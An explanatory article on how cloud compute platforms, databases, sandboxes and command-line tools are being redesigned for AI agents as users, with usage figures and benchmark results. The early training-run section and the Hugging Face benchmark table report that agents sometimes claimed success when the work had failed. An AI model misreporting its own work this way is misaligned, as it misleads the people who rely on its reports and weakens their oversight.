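# Compute platforms for AI agents: how design and safety change when the user is a model

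## What does it mean for a model to be a compute platform's customer?

A compute platform is a service that rents out machines, storage and networks and runs its customers' code on them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest. Microsoft and Google sell similar services, and smaller companies specialise in databases, website hosting or graphics processors for training AI models. Start-ups once had to buy servers and find a data centre for them before they could build anything. The early cloud let developers reach computing resources through software interfaces instead, as Furrier (2026) recalls in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*. The platforms were built around these human developers, who read documentation, look at charts, type passwords and sometimes forget to switch things off.

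Much of the newer use of compute platforms comes from AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through software, reading the result and choosing again. Agents now start machines, create databases and submit training runs, usually because a person gave them a task that requires it.

There are four main ways to operate a platform. A web dashboard, or console, offers buttons and charts. A command line takes typed commands in a terminal. A software library, often called an SDK, gives a programmer functions to call from a program. The programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that the platform's servers accept. It underlies the other three, so a click in the dashboard usually becomes one of those requests. Agents mostly use the command line, the SDK and the API, which are all text-based. Some agents can operate a web page from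 screenshots, but a command is shorter and its output is already text. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, slightly overstates the problem when it argues that an agent's loop breaks as soon as a step requires clicks in a console.

### One agent, one training run

Suppose a person asks an agent to train a small model that sorts customer emails by topic with more than 90% accuracy. The agent's language model can only produce text. A program around it, called the harness, finds the actions in that text, passes them to the right tool and returns the output to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for writing code.

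The model writes a training script and the harness saves it. The harness may first run the script in a sandbox, an isolated and usually short-lived environment where a mistake cannot damage the person's own files. The script works on ten emails, but the full run needs a bigger machine, so the agent submits a job, which can keep running after whoever submitted it disconnects. On Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and rents out machines, the command would be something like `hf jobs run --detach python:3.12 python train.py`. Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) includes an example reply, which contains a confirmation that the job has started, an identifier for it, and the exact command that fetches its logs.

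Before it runs anything, the platform checks a credential, which is a secret or signed object that proves who is calling and what the caller may do. In this case the person logged in that morning and the agent's requests carry the person's credential, so a request the agent composed can look identical to one the person typed. The person is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *AX* (Roberts, 2025) describes agents as delegates of end users, whose work extends the user's authority.

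Next the agent fetches the logs, which in this example show that the job ran out of memory after four minutes. The log text has to fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, along with the original request, the script and all the earlier output. The window is measured in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and a log of fifty thousand lines can easily leave too little room for the task itself. Here the log is short. The model changes the script to process fewer emails at a time, and the agent submits a second job, which finishes at 87%. After one more change, a third job reaches 91%, and the agent reports back.

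The person may have seen only one request and one answer, and that answer may be false. Agents sometimes report success when the work has not gone through, so when Hugging Face tested agents on tasks like these, it checked every result against its own servers.

### Workload, operator, customer

Talk of "agents in the cloud" covers three situations, and company announcements slide between them.

An agent can be a workload. A firm might build an agent that answers support questions and pay a platform to run it, as it would for any other program. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said at the company's conference in December 2026 that agents may have a new architecture but run on familiar hardware, according to *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026). He was promoting one of AWS's existing lines of chips at the time. Vercel, which sells software for running agents, stresses that they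 differ from other programs because they run for longer, work in many steps, call several models and execute code that nobody has vetted. In both accounts, people can still configure everything.

An agent can also be the operator, meaning that it sends the platform its commands. The clearest early case is Replit Agent, which turns a written request into a working application and creates the databases such applications need on Neon, a database platform. *Neon Welcomes OpenAI's Nick Turley to Board of Directors* (Shamgunov, 2025) reports that soon after Replit Agent launched, it was creating new databases every few seconds. Neon's customer in this arrangement is the company, Replit.

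A customer ordinarily chooses a supplier and pays it. Agents already do some of the choosing. A person who asks for "a website with a login" rarely names a database, so the agent picks one, and its vendor gains a user. The analyst Sarbjeet Johal makes this point in *Cloud 2.0 builds AI primitives as agents become developers* (Stevens, 2026) and adds that agents also choose the programming language and runtime. Mastykarz (2026), writing for Microsoft's developers, observes that coding agents now pick the software library too.

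In every case so far, the bill goes to a company or a person, and Hugging Face describes agents on its own service as working "almost always on behalf of a person". So when Garman told Furrier that "agents are customers", he was partly right about who chooses the service, but not about who pays for it.

One piece of software can be in all three positions at once. A coding agent might run in a rented sandbox, launch jobs on a second platform, and have chosen that second platform itself. Vercel reports that projects deployed by coding agents are 20 times more likely to call AI models than projects deployed by people, so agents as operators are producing much of the new agent workload. *Rebuilding the Cloud for AI Agent Code*, a Software Engineering Daily podcast episode with the head of the hosting company Render, distinguishes two of the trends. Platforms run more code that a model wrote and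 few people reviewed, and agents have begun to start and stop services directly.

The concerns depend on the agent's role. When the agent is a workload, the platform has to stop untrusted code from reaching neighbouring workloads. When it is an operator, the concern is authority, such as which database it may delete and whether anyone agreed to that. When it chooses the supplier, its principal wants to know whether it picked the one that suits the task or merely the one that appears most often in its training data.

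### What designers took for granted about users

Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies built traditional transaction databases around human workflows, with predictable transactions, rare changes to the data's structure, and manual setup. Databricks sells a replacement, so it has a reason to emphasize the mismatch with agents, but the observation holds well beyond databases. Older platforms are built on at least six assumptions about their users.

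- Someone is watching the screen. Designers shorten tables to fit the window and use green and red for success and failure. An agent that receives a shortened table has lost the rest of it, and colour codes reach it as stray characters.
- Someone will answer a prompt. "Are you sure?" is a sensible safeguard for a person. An agent often has no means of pressing the key, and the command hangs.
- The user remembers the last session. A person recalls leaving a machine running overnight. A fresh agent session contains only what the harness puts into it, and in a long session the early part can drop out of the context window. Hugging Face lists lost context, along with timeouts, among the reasons why agents repeat commands they have already run.
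- The user works at human speed. Furrier gives the example of a business analyst who runs a query, looks at the result and decides what to ask next, where an agent might split the question into hundreds or thousands of queries and run them simultaneously. Prices can rest on the same assumption. PingCAP, the company behind the database TiDB, points out that five dollars a month for each database becomes unaffordable once every agent creates its own.
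- Each user has one account. A single person may now have several agents working under one login, while a service like Replit's can create databases for a great many people through one commercial relationship.
- The user answers for what happens. Terms of service, invoices and bans work because there is somebody who can pay, or who minds losing access. A platform can cancel an agent's credential, but that deters only the principal, who may not know what the agent did.

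Programs have called cloud APIs for as long as the APIs have existed, with nobody watching or available to answer a prompt. But a conventional script repeats steps that a person worked out in advance, usually after reading the documentation and testing the result. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so it needs the explanations and warnings that designers wrote for people, even though it runs, like a script, without a person present.

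In 2025 Mathias Biilmann, chief executive of the web-hosting company Netlify, named the design problem agent experience (AX), by analogy with user experience and developer experience. Netlify's *Agent Experience* divides it into how well an agent can discover what a service does, call it reliably, and recover when something goes wrong. By October 2026, Mastykarz had introduced a Microsoft playbook for practitioners with the term in its title.

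### How much of the use comes from agents

Every available count is substantial, but the counts measure different things, and most come from companies that sell to agent builders.

Hugging Face has published the most detail. In April 2026 it began to label requests that come from coding agents (a later section explains how). By early June, it had counted 39,500 users and 48.6 million requests through Claude Code, and 34,800 users and 36.4 million requests through Codex. That is more than a thousand requests per user in about two months. These figures are unusual because they are actual counts of something clearly defined, but they cover only traffic through Hugging Face's Python library and the command-line tool built on it. They exclude agents that call the API directly.

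A public dataset from Hugging Face gives each harness's monthly share of this labelled traffic, but such figures are easily distorted. Claude Code's share of requests was 68% in April, 6% in May and 24% in June. Over the same months, the share of agents with no recognised name went from 5% to 60% and then to 38%. Hugging Face warns against comparisons with April, when the labels were still being rolled out. The dip in May probably reflects missing labels more than people giving up Claude Code.

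The dataset cannot show what fraction of all use comes from agents, because Hugging Face publishes only shares within agent traffic. Delangue (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote on X on 20 April that most of its usage was now coming from agents. He may well be right, but he wrote this less than three weeks after the labelling started, and readers cannot check the claim against the public figures.

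The most dramatic percentages are for databases. In February 2025 Shamgunov reported that code-generating tools were creating more databases on Neon than people were. Databricks, which has since bought Neon, reports that agents created 80% of new databases on Neon in October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier, and 97% of new branches, which are isolated working copies of a database for testing. The report's list of key findings applies the 80% figure to databases in general, but the evidence covers only Neon, whose customers include the makers of app-building agents. The report's description of its methods also doesn't explain how Neon distinguished agents from people.

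The figure of over 90% for TiDB comes from one customer, Manus, whose product is itself an agent, so it can't be generalized to TiDB's other customers. In an article for PingCAP, its co-founder Ed Huang writes that agents created more than 90% of new database instances at Manus, and that about 99% of the instances were used only once.

Vercel, a web hosting company, says that as of September 2026 coding agents started more than half of all deployments, which put new versions of applications online. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the share was under 3% six months before it passed half. Vercel does not describe how it recognises an agent.

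Garman's remarks from December 2026 are often repeated. In the interview with Furrier, he called agents "the super users of the cloud today". In the keynote that Albertson covered the same day, the wording was that agents are becoming "the super users of data", a narrower claim about a change still under way. Both remarks came as AWS launched products for governing agents. They are good evidence of where the largest platform is investing, but they are not counts.

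Independent researchers have measured the use of agents in writing code. *Agentic Much* (2026) looked for the traces that coding agents leave in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, and estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted one by February 2026. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and found signs of an agent in 17.8% of them. Both methods miss agents that leave no visible trace. Even so, these figures are far below 80% or 90%, and it would be a mistake to apply a percentage from an agent-heavy database service to software at large.

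These figures can't be added into one number for "agent use" because they count different things, including users, requests, databases, deployments, projects and pull requests. The same work can also be counted several times, since an agent that builds one application might create a database on Neon, deploy the application on Vercel and open a pull request on GitHub. Even Hugging Face's two user counts, which total 74,300, can't be added to get a number of people, because someone who uses both Claude Code and Codex appears in each.

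The database figures also count every database created, however briefly it lasts. If a person creates one database and runs it all year, while agents create nine and use each for ten minutes, agents account for 90% of the databases but only about 0.02% of the hours. Real agents also run large and long jobs, so their true share of computing could be far higher than in this example. Finding that share would require data on machine hours or spending, and none of the published figures measures agents' share of either.

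## How do agents use computing resources differently from people?

Agents do much of their work by trial and error, faster than any person could. The closest study of this behaviour is *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), a paper on databases by Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They named the behaviour agentic speculation and presented the paper at CIDR, a database conference, in January 2026.

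An agent that meets a database for the first time doesn't know which tables it contains or what the columns mean. It can send hundreds of queries to find out, and mix these with partial attempts at the task itself. Agentic speculation is this whole process of fast, exploratory querying. If the task is to explain why coffee sales in Berkeley fell, several agents might each pursue a different explanation. If it is to find a new crew for a delayed flight, they might try out dozens of updates on separate copies of the data and discard all but one. Liu and colleagues attribute four properties to agentic speculation:

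- Scale: agents send many requests, in sequence or simultaneously, and extra attempts improve their answers.
- Heterogeneity: requests range from a glance at the list of tables to a complete solution, and a rough answer is often enough for the early ones.
- Redundancy: many requests repeat work that the database has just done.
- Steerability: extra information in the database's replies can change what an agent tries next.

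### The Berkeley experiments

The first experiment used BIRD, a benchmark of plain-English questions that a model has to turn into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Liu and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In the parallel version, up to 50 agents worked on each question independently and another agent picked one of their answers. In the sequential version, a single agent kept sending queries until it settled on an answer. Success rates rose with the number of attempts, by 14% to 70% in relative terms. The absolute rates in the paper's charts run from roughly 35% to 70%.

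The researchers measured redundancy by examining query plans, the trees of steps a database follows to answer a query, such as reading a table, filtering its rows and joining them to another table. Among the plans from GPT-4o-mini's 50 attempts at a question, often fewer than 10–20% of the parts of a given size were distinct. If the attempts contained 1,000 such parts, the database could compute perhaps 150 of them and reuse the results for the rest. But 50 attempts by one model at one question are bound to overlap, so savings across unrelated tasks would probably be smaller. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which analyzed 24 hours of activity from three deployed agents, also reports many repeated tool requests across sessions.

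In the second, harder experiment, OpenAI's o3 model had to combine data from two different database systems, for example by cleaning up customer records in one before matching them to activity in the other. It attempted 22 tasks twice each and got about half right. The researchers labelled every action by hand. An average attempt took 12.67 SQL queries. It included about seven actions that explored tables and columns, and only 1.26 that attempted the entire query. The model explored mostly at the start, but every kind of action occurred throughout.

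The researchers then repeated the tasks with hints from human experts, such as which column held the relevant information. The average number of queries fell 18%, to 10.38, and attempts at part of the query fell 37%. This is probably close to the best case, since a database would have to generate such hints automatically. The comparison covers only the number of queries, so it doesn't show whether hints led to more correct answers.

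### A database designed for speculation

Based on these results, Liu and colleagues propose an architecture in which an agent would send the database a "probe" containing one or more SQL queries and a brief in ordinary language. In the brief, the agent would state its goal, whether it is still exploring, and how exact the answer needs to be. An agent comparing sales on the two US coasts could ask for figures from any two states on each coast, and the database would choose the states that take the least work to query.

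A language model inside the database would interpret the brief. An optimizer would then decide which queries to run and how precisely, aiming to return just enough for the agent to choose its next step. Other agents inside the database would add hints to the results. They might explain that a query found nothing because the table has "California" where the agent wrote "CA", or warn that the next query will use a lot of computing resources. A memory store would keep what earlier agents had learned about the data.

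For updates, the design needs database branches that use little storage because they share all the data they haven't changed. At Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, which undo changes. Two of the paper's authors, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, co-founded Databricks, which owns Neon.

The experiments support the description of agents' behaviour much better than the architecture, which is still a research proposal. Liu and colleagues point out some ways the architecture could backfire. An answer that is too rough prompts follow-up queries, and together these can use more computing resources than an exact answer would. Out-of-date entries in the memory store could lead agents to wrong results, and sharing answers between agents that work for different people could reveal private information.

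### How a sandbox starts

Agents that write code also need somewhere to run it. A sandbox usually begins as an image, a bundle of files that includes a programming language, the packages the code needs and parts of an operating system. The platform chooses a server, copies the image there if necessary, unpacks it and starts the sandbox.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed these steps for an image with three common Python packages. When the server had no copy of the image, the sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0 of those seconds, while starting the sandbox and loading the packages took 2.1.

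Many sandboxes are containers. All the containers on a server share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and rely on it to keep their files and programs apart. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let code in one container reach the others. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so code that breaks the kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. MicroVMs use more memory than containers and take longer to start. On the platform that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built for its own use, a single server has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, according to Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*.

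Platforms treat model-written code as untrusted because they can't know in advance what it will do, and often nobody reads it before it runs. An agent can cause trouble without being malicious, and Huang and colleagues list corrupted file systems, exhausted resources and interference with other work on the same server. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that one compromised container can reach the files and credentials of every other. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and spent over a year building its own microVMs, overstates the danger a little, since the code must first exploit a flaw in the kernel. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks but runs them inside a larger virtual machine as a second barrier.

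Cloudflare's *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) promotes isolates, a lighter way to separate pieces of code without giving each a container. Cloudflare says an isolate starts in a few milliseconds, about 100 times faster than a container, but concedes that coding agents need containers because these agents use a file system, a command line and arbitrary programs.

### Saving and copying a machine

A snapshot is a saved state of a machine that a platform can use to resume or copy the machine. A full snapshot includes the memory of running programs as well as the files. Restoring one saves time even when every package is already on the server. Sivaraman and colleagues needed 1.0 to 2.8 seconds to load a package normally, but 0.29 to 0.42 seconds to restore a snapshot in which it was already loaded. Snapshots also let a platform shut down a machine while its agent waits, which might take hours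 if the agent has proposed a code change and needs a review. Cognition does this and resumes the machine when the reviewer's comments arrive.

Copying a machine is useful when an agent has more than one idea to try. Suppose the agent has spent ten minutes setting up a project and sees two possible fixes for a bug. The platform can copy the machine so that the agent can try one fix in each copy and keep whichever passes the tests. The platform can also copy the copies, and the agent can return to an earlier state when an attempt fails.

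The platform has to save memory and files together. If it restores only the files, running programs may refer to files that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how long saving and restoring take in a code-repair task where an agent explores a tree of possible fixes. With E2B, an existing sandbox system, each save took 1.07 seconds and each restore 0.42 seconds. DeltaBox took about 11 and 2 milliseconds because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, on average 12% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Managing these states took 39–51% of the total time with the older systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The comparison comes from DeltaBox's own developers, but the gap is far too large to be explained by differences in settings.

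A snapshot covers only the machine. If two branches each send an email, the recipient gets two, and restoring the earlier state recalls neither.

### What is a fast start worth?

Daytona, a start-up that rents sandboxes, has built its business on snapshots, which it places on its servers' drives in advance. It then attaches processing power and memory when an agent needs a machine. Its chief executive, Ivan Burazin, told Kahn that it can set up a sandbox in 60 milliseconds (*Daytona, a startup building the 'agentic cloud,' valued at $1 billion*, 2026). Kahn writes that setting up a virtual machine at a large cloud provider takes between 30 seconds and many minutes.

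An agent that needs 50 new machines one after another would wait 25 minutes if each takes 30 seconds to start, but three seconds if each takes 60 milliseconds. The difference shrinks if the agent can start all 50 at once, since the slower machines might then all be ready in about 30 seconds. It also matters less when the work takes a long time. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded the code that an agent wrote for three sets of data-analysis tasks and replayed it on their own fast-starting system. Start-up time fell by a factor of 9.1, but total replay time fell only from 4.40 to 3.35 hours, excluding the time the model spent generating text. On the set with the shortest tasks, the whole replay ran 13 times faster.

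A machine may not be ready for the task even after it has started. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. If the machine's snapshot lacks those packages, the agent has to wait again.

Published start-up times cover different things:

| What the time covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine at a large cloud | 30 seconds to many minutes | Kahn |
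| Container with three packages, image not yet on the server | 17.4 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues, measured |
| Restoring an E2B snapshot until the agent responds | 0.42 seconds | Dong and colleagues, measured |
| Restoring a snapshot with one package loaded | 0.29–0.42 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues, measured |
| Daytona sandbox | 0.06 seconds | Daytona's chief executive, in Kahn |
| Returning to an earlier state in DeltaBox | 0.002 seconds | Dong and colleagues, measured |

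The comparison between Daytona and the large clouds is between a prepared snapshot and an ordinary virtual machine. AWS and Google now sell snapshot-based sandboxes too, but these sources include no speed comparison between those sandboxes and Daytona.

### Idle machines and sudden bursts

Most sandboxes do little most of the time because they are waiting for the model to generate its next action. On DeepSeek's platform, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processing power they had requested. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) found that processors were idle more than 80% of the time in their tests. A platform can therefore run many sandboxes on each processor core. DeepSeek has run about 380,000 at once on some 30,000 cores, or nearly 13 per core. Memory is harder to share because a waiting sandbox keeps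 its programs loaded.

Demand for new sandboxes can also jump within a second, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a large batch of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, and they all start at about the same time. Akshat Bubna, the technical chief of the compute platform Modal, says in Latent Space's *Why AI Infrastructure must evolve for Agent Experience* that a batch sometimes needs 100,000 sandboxes. Modal sells sandboxes, but measurements from companies' own training runs make the figure believable. DeepSeek's largest jobs request up to 32,000 sandboxes each, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training a later model pushed demand to millions at once.

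In the same interview, Bubna agrees that sandboxes for agents are "not that bursty" outside reinforcement learning. Accounts of the "agent cloud" often fail to distinguish reinforcement learning from other uses. Latent Space reports that training and evaluation grew from nothing to roughly half of Daytona's usage within months. Much of the most extreme demand therefore comes from companies that build agents, and a business that only uses a few may never have similar demand.

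Bursts of requests make capacity hard to plan. *Sandman* (2026) describes training runs that averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each. In one series of runs, requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in a single second. A platform that could start only 1.8 sandboxes per second would need 73 seconds to handle that second's requests, while one built for the peak would leave most of its capacity unused. More processors may not help, because each request also passes through shared systems for admission, scheduling and network setup. A platform can start some machines in advance, but these take up memory and can't serve a task that needs a different image. DeepSeek handles peaks by sending some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines when its own servers are more than 80% full.

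Steady growth can also strain a platform. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*, GitHub began carrying out a plan in October 2025 to expand capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to prepare for thirty times its current scale. GitHub (2026) reported five incidents of degraded service in August 2026, while it was moving to Microsoft's cloud for more capacity, but it did not blame agents for them.

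Bursts also complicate rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer can send in a given period. A cap of 60 new machines a minute would rarely affect a person, but it would block an agent that wants 100 copies at once, even if the agent then created nothing for an hour. A cap on how many machines run at the same time more closely reflects the platform's scarce resources, and DeepSeek sets this kind of cap for each user.

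Pricing by seat, a fixed fee for each person, has a similar weakness. It works when each person can use only a limited amount of computing, but an employee with 20 agents may use 20 machines while paying for one seat. Providers can instead charge for machine time, as GitHub does for part of this work. GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* notes that its AI code review uses minutes on Actions, the service that runs customers' automated jobs.

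Customers who pay for machine time also pay for idle time, so they have a reason to suspend sandboxes between steps. Park and colleagues applied AWS's prices for snapshot-based sandboxes to records of agents at work. Suspending the sandbox after every action cut the cost of machine time by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring it raised the total bill to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

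### Do agents need a new kind of cloud?

Burazin argues that the large clouds built nearly everything on a few core services, which they tuned to keep hardware busy. He told Kahn that they would have to create a whole new company inside their existing ones to match Daytona, though he conceded that they could do it. Bubna criticizes Kubernetes, the standard system for placing containers on servers, which he says suits web servers that grow slowly.

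Cloudflare, an established provider, also argues that each agent needs its own environment, whereas a traditional application serves many people from identical copies. It estimates that if more than 100 million US knowledge workers had an agent and 15% used it at once, there would be 24 million simultaneous sessions, which would need 500,000 to a million server processors. The calculation is loose, since 15% of 100 million is only 15 million. Cloudflare proposes using isolates, a technology it has sold for eight years, which suggests that an older platform can adapt.

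DeepSeek provides better evidence for the start-ups' side, because it built its platform for its own use. It chose a custom scheduler over Kubernetes. The scheduler samples a few suitable servers and picks the least loaded. Its information may be slightly out of date, and a server that is already full rejects the request. This design is faster but lacks a precise view of the whole system. Standard tools do seem to be a poor fit for hundreds of thousands of sandboxes.

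Agents can still run on the same underlying machines as people. DeepSeek's overflow runs on ordinary cloud virtual machines with DeepSeek's own container software, and Modal draws its capacity from 17 cloud providers. The new parts are mostly software for scheduling, snapshots and moving sandbox images, which large cloud providers can also write. AWS's Lambda MicroVMs and Google's Agent Sandbox, which runs on Google's Kubernetes service, save and restore idle sandboxes.

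Researchers and platform operators have measured the idle time, training bursts, slow downloads and gains from snapshots. Daytona's 60-millisecond figure, the difficulty of catching up and Bubna's report that agents work faster on Modal than elsewhere are all sellers' claims. A company that trains agents therefore has a strong case for using a specialised platform. A company whose agents start a few dozen machines a day could avoid most of the wait by keeping its images on the servers it already rents.

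## What should commands and documentation look like when a model reads them?

Early agents mostly worked through tools built for people, especially the Linux shell, which runs typed commands. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) instead gave a model its own commands for searching, viewing and editing code, which they called an agent-computer interface. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18.0% of 300 real software bugs with these commands and 11.0% with the shell alone. Some conveniences borrowed from human tools lowered the score. It fell to 12.7% when the file viewer showed whole files instead of 100 lines at a time, and to 12.0% when the search command presented matches one by one, as a code editor does. The model did better with no special search command (15.7%). With one-by-one search, the agent tended to go through every match and use up its budget.

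Better models have since made most of these special commands unnecessary. The SWE-agent team later released a version of about 100 lines whose only tool is the shell, and it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bugs. SWE-bench now uses that version to compare models. But the interface still affects how many steps and tokens an agent uses and how consistently it succeeds. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models six sets of tools with nearly the same abilities and recorded 11,700 runs. Success rates were similar, but agents that wrote blocks of Python instead of separate tool calls needed 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. Adding simple search, view and edit tools to the shell raised the weakest model's chance of solving the same task nine times in a row from 2.0% to 9.4%.

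### One command, two outputs

Hugging Face's command-line tool, `hf`, can upload models, create repositories and run jobs. The company built it for people and reworked it in 2026 to serve agents as well. Harnesses such as Claude Code set an environment variable, a named value that other programs on the machine can read, and `hf` uses it to choose an output format. The command itself stays the same. For example, `hf models ls --author Qwen --sort downloads --limit 3` lists the three most downloaded models from Qwen, a family of Chinese open models. This is how part of the second entry appears in each format:

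| Field | For a person | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins... | Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Created | 2024-09-17 | 2024-09-17T14:10:29+00:00 |
| Private | (blank) | False |
| Tags | The first tag and part of the second | All 15 tags |

The shortened name is the most serious problem for an agent. A person can guess the ending or widen the window, but an agent that copies `Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins...` into a download command gets an error. If it guesses, it has to choose among several real models whose names begin the same way.

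The agent's version also leaves out the colour codes, which usually just waste tokens. Interactive menus can be a bigger problem, because an agent may be unable to use them. Mistral AI's *Spaces* (2026) describes an internal tool that opened with a menu, which people operated with the arrow keys. An agent received the codes for drawing the menu but could not move through it, so Mistral added an option, `--components`, that accepts the same choices as text.

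The agent's format separates values with a single tab, while the human table uses runs of spaces to line up its columns. JSON, the most common format for exchanging data between programs, repeats every field's name in every record, whereas a tab-separated list gives the names once at the top. An agent can get JSON with `--json`, or only the identifiers with `-q`.

Programs have two output channels, standard output and standard error. `hf` sends data to standard output and hints, warnings and errors to standard error, so an agent can pass a list of models to another program without hints mixed in with the names. Many hints include the next command with the identifier already filled in, like the log command in the earlier training example.

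Command names consistently put the type of resource before the verb, as in `hf repos create` and `hf collections delete`, so an agent that has used one command can guess others. Every help text ends with examples to copy, which Hugging Face says agents match against much faster than they parse a description. The options are not fully consistent. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, `-q` reduces progress messages in one command for synchronising files but prints identifiers elsewhere. Login also has a version for agents, which prints a web address and a code for the agent to pass on, then waits up to 15 minutes for the person to approve.

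Designers disagree about how much a command should print. Hugging Face gives an agent every column in full, including fifteen tags when the task may need only a name. *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* (Poehnelt, 2026) warns that a single Gmail message can fill much of a context window, and Poehnelt's command-line tool for Google Workspace instructs agents to request only the fields they need. Chen's *AXI* offers ten principles for agents' tools, which by SourceForge's summary include returning few fields and truncating output. These approaches can be partly combined, because leaving out a column does no harm if the agent can ask for it, while cutting a name in half makes it useless. SWE-agent's search command withheld its results when there were more than 50 and suggested a narrower query. A sensible default would be to print a few columns with complete values and a note about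 what else is available.

### Hugging Face's benchmark

Hugging Face wrote 18 tasks that a user might request, such as uploading a folder without certain files or opening a pull request that adds a licence. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, attempted each task ten times under three conditions. In the first, the agent had `hf`. In the second, it also had a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads into its context. This skill was a compact list of `hf` commands and their main options. In the third, the agent had no `hf` and had to use Hugging Face's Python library or send its own API requests with curl.

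Each run began in a fresh session, and there were about 520 runs per agent after the company capped the number of attempts at one task that cost money. The grades came from the company's server checks, such as whether a new branch existed. The main results compare `hf` plus its skill with no `hf`:

| Agent | Access | Success | Tokens, relative to `hf` | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
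| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | `hf` with skill | 0.94 | 1 | 2 of 163 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | curl or Python library | 0.84 | 1.3–1.6 | 11 of 163 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | `hf` with skill | 0.93 | 1 | 3 of 163 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | curl or Python library | 0.92 | 1.6–1.8 | 10 of 163 |

For the 17 tasks that had a solution, the last column counts runs in which the agent reported success but the service showed otherwise.

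Without `hf`, Sonnet 4.6 often failed at tasks that changed something on the service. GPT-5.5 mostly completed them, and its success rates with and without `hf` differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Stronger models may therefore need the tool less to complete tasks, though they still save tokens with it. Codex succeeded about equally often either way, but it wrongly reported success more than three times as often without `hf`. This may be because a failed command returns a plain error, while a chain of handwritten requests can fail in the middle and still end normally.

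The token savings varied greatly by task. These are the ratios for GPT-5.5:

| Task | Tokens without `hf` ÷ tokens with it |
|---|---|
| Create a storage bucket, synchronise it and remove old files | 6.0 |
| Rank organisations by their trending models | 4.1 |
| Create a repository with a branch and a tag | 2.4 |
| Delete files | 2.4 |
| Copy files between repositories | 2.4 |
| Fetch details of a batch of models | 0.5 |
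| Count the rows of a dataset | 0.3 |

The tasks at the top need several dependent steps, which `hf` combines into a few commands. The tasks at the bottom need only a simple read, and `hf` used two to three times as many tokens as the alternatives on those. Hugging Face's headline figure of "up to 6×" comes from the bucket task alone.

The skill reduced the average number of commands per run from 10.4 to 6.9 with Claude Code and from 10.1 to 7.3 with Codex, because the agents no longer searched the help texts for the right command. The skill didn't make the agents more reliable. Token use stayed about the same or rose slightly, since the skill takes up space in the context. This would probably matter less in a long session, where the agent loads the skill once for many tasks, but Hugging Face tested only one task per session.

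Hugging Face tested its own product on tasks that it chose, although it graded them strictly and published sample transcripts. Newer models have also appeared, and by November 2026 Microsoft was running its own tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark compares using `hf` with using no command-line tool, rather than comparing the new output for agents with the old output for people. An agent reading the old coloured, shortened tables might have done nearly as well. The results mostly show the value of combining many API requests into one command, which people have always liked too.

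### Typed schemas and tool servers

A typed schema describes an operation precisely enough for a program to check a request before carrying it out. A schema for starting a job might require an image name as text, a time limit as a whole number of minutes, and a graphics processor from a fixed list. If an agent asks for a processor that isn't on the list, the request fails before anyone pays for a machine. Poehnelt's tool prints the schema of any operation on request, so the agent can look up what the service accepts today instead of relying on old documentation in its training data.

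Poehnelt also recommends that agents send their input as JSON. Command-line options, or flags, such as `--replicas 3`, form a flat list, which is awkward when a deployment has two services with separate memory limits. JSON can nest each limit inside its service. Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) tested this advice with an invented deployment tool that took more than 30 values. One version accepted flags and the other accepted JSON, and five models tried each version five times.

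All 25 attempts with flags were correct, compared with 20 of 25 with JSON. JSON also cost 4 to 11 times as much. The models usually wrote valid JSON but had trouble passing it on the command line, where the shell treats quotation marks as special characters. Most of the extra cost came from attempts to work around this. The main experiment used PowerShell on Windows. When Microsoft repeated it for one model with Bash on a Mac, JSON cost 1.5 times as much as flags, down from 9 times. The test is therefore a good argument against long JSON strings in PowerShell, but a much weaker one against structured input in general.

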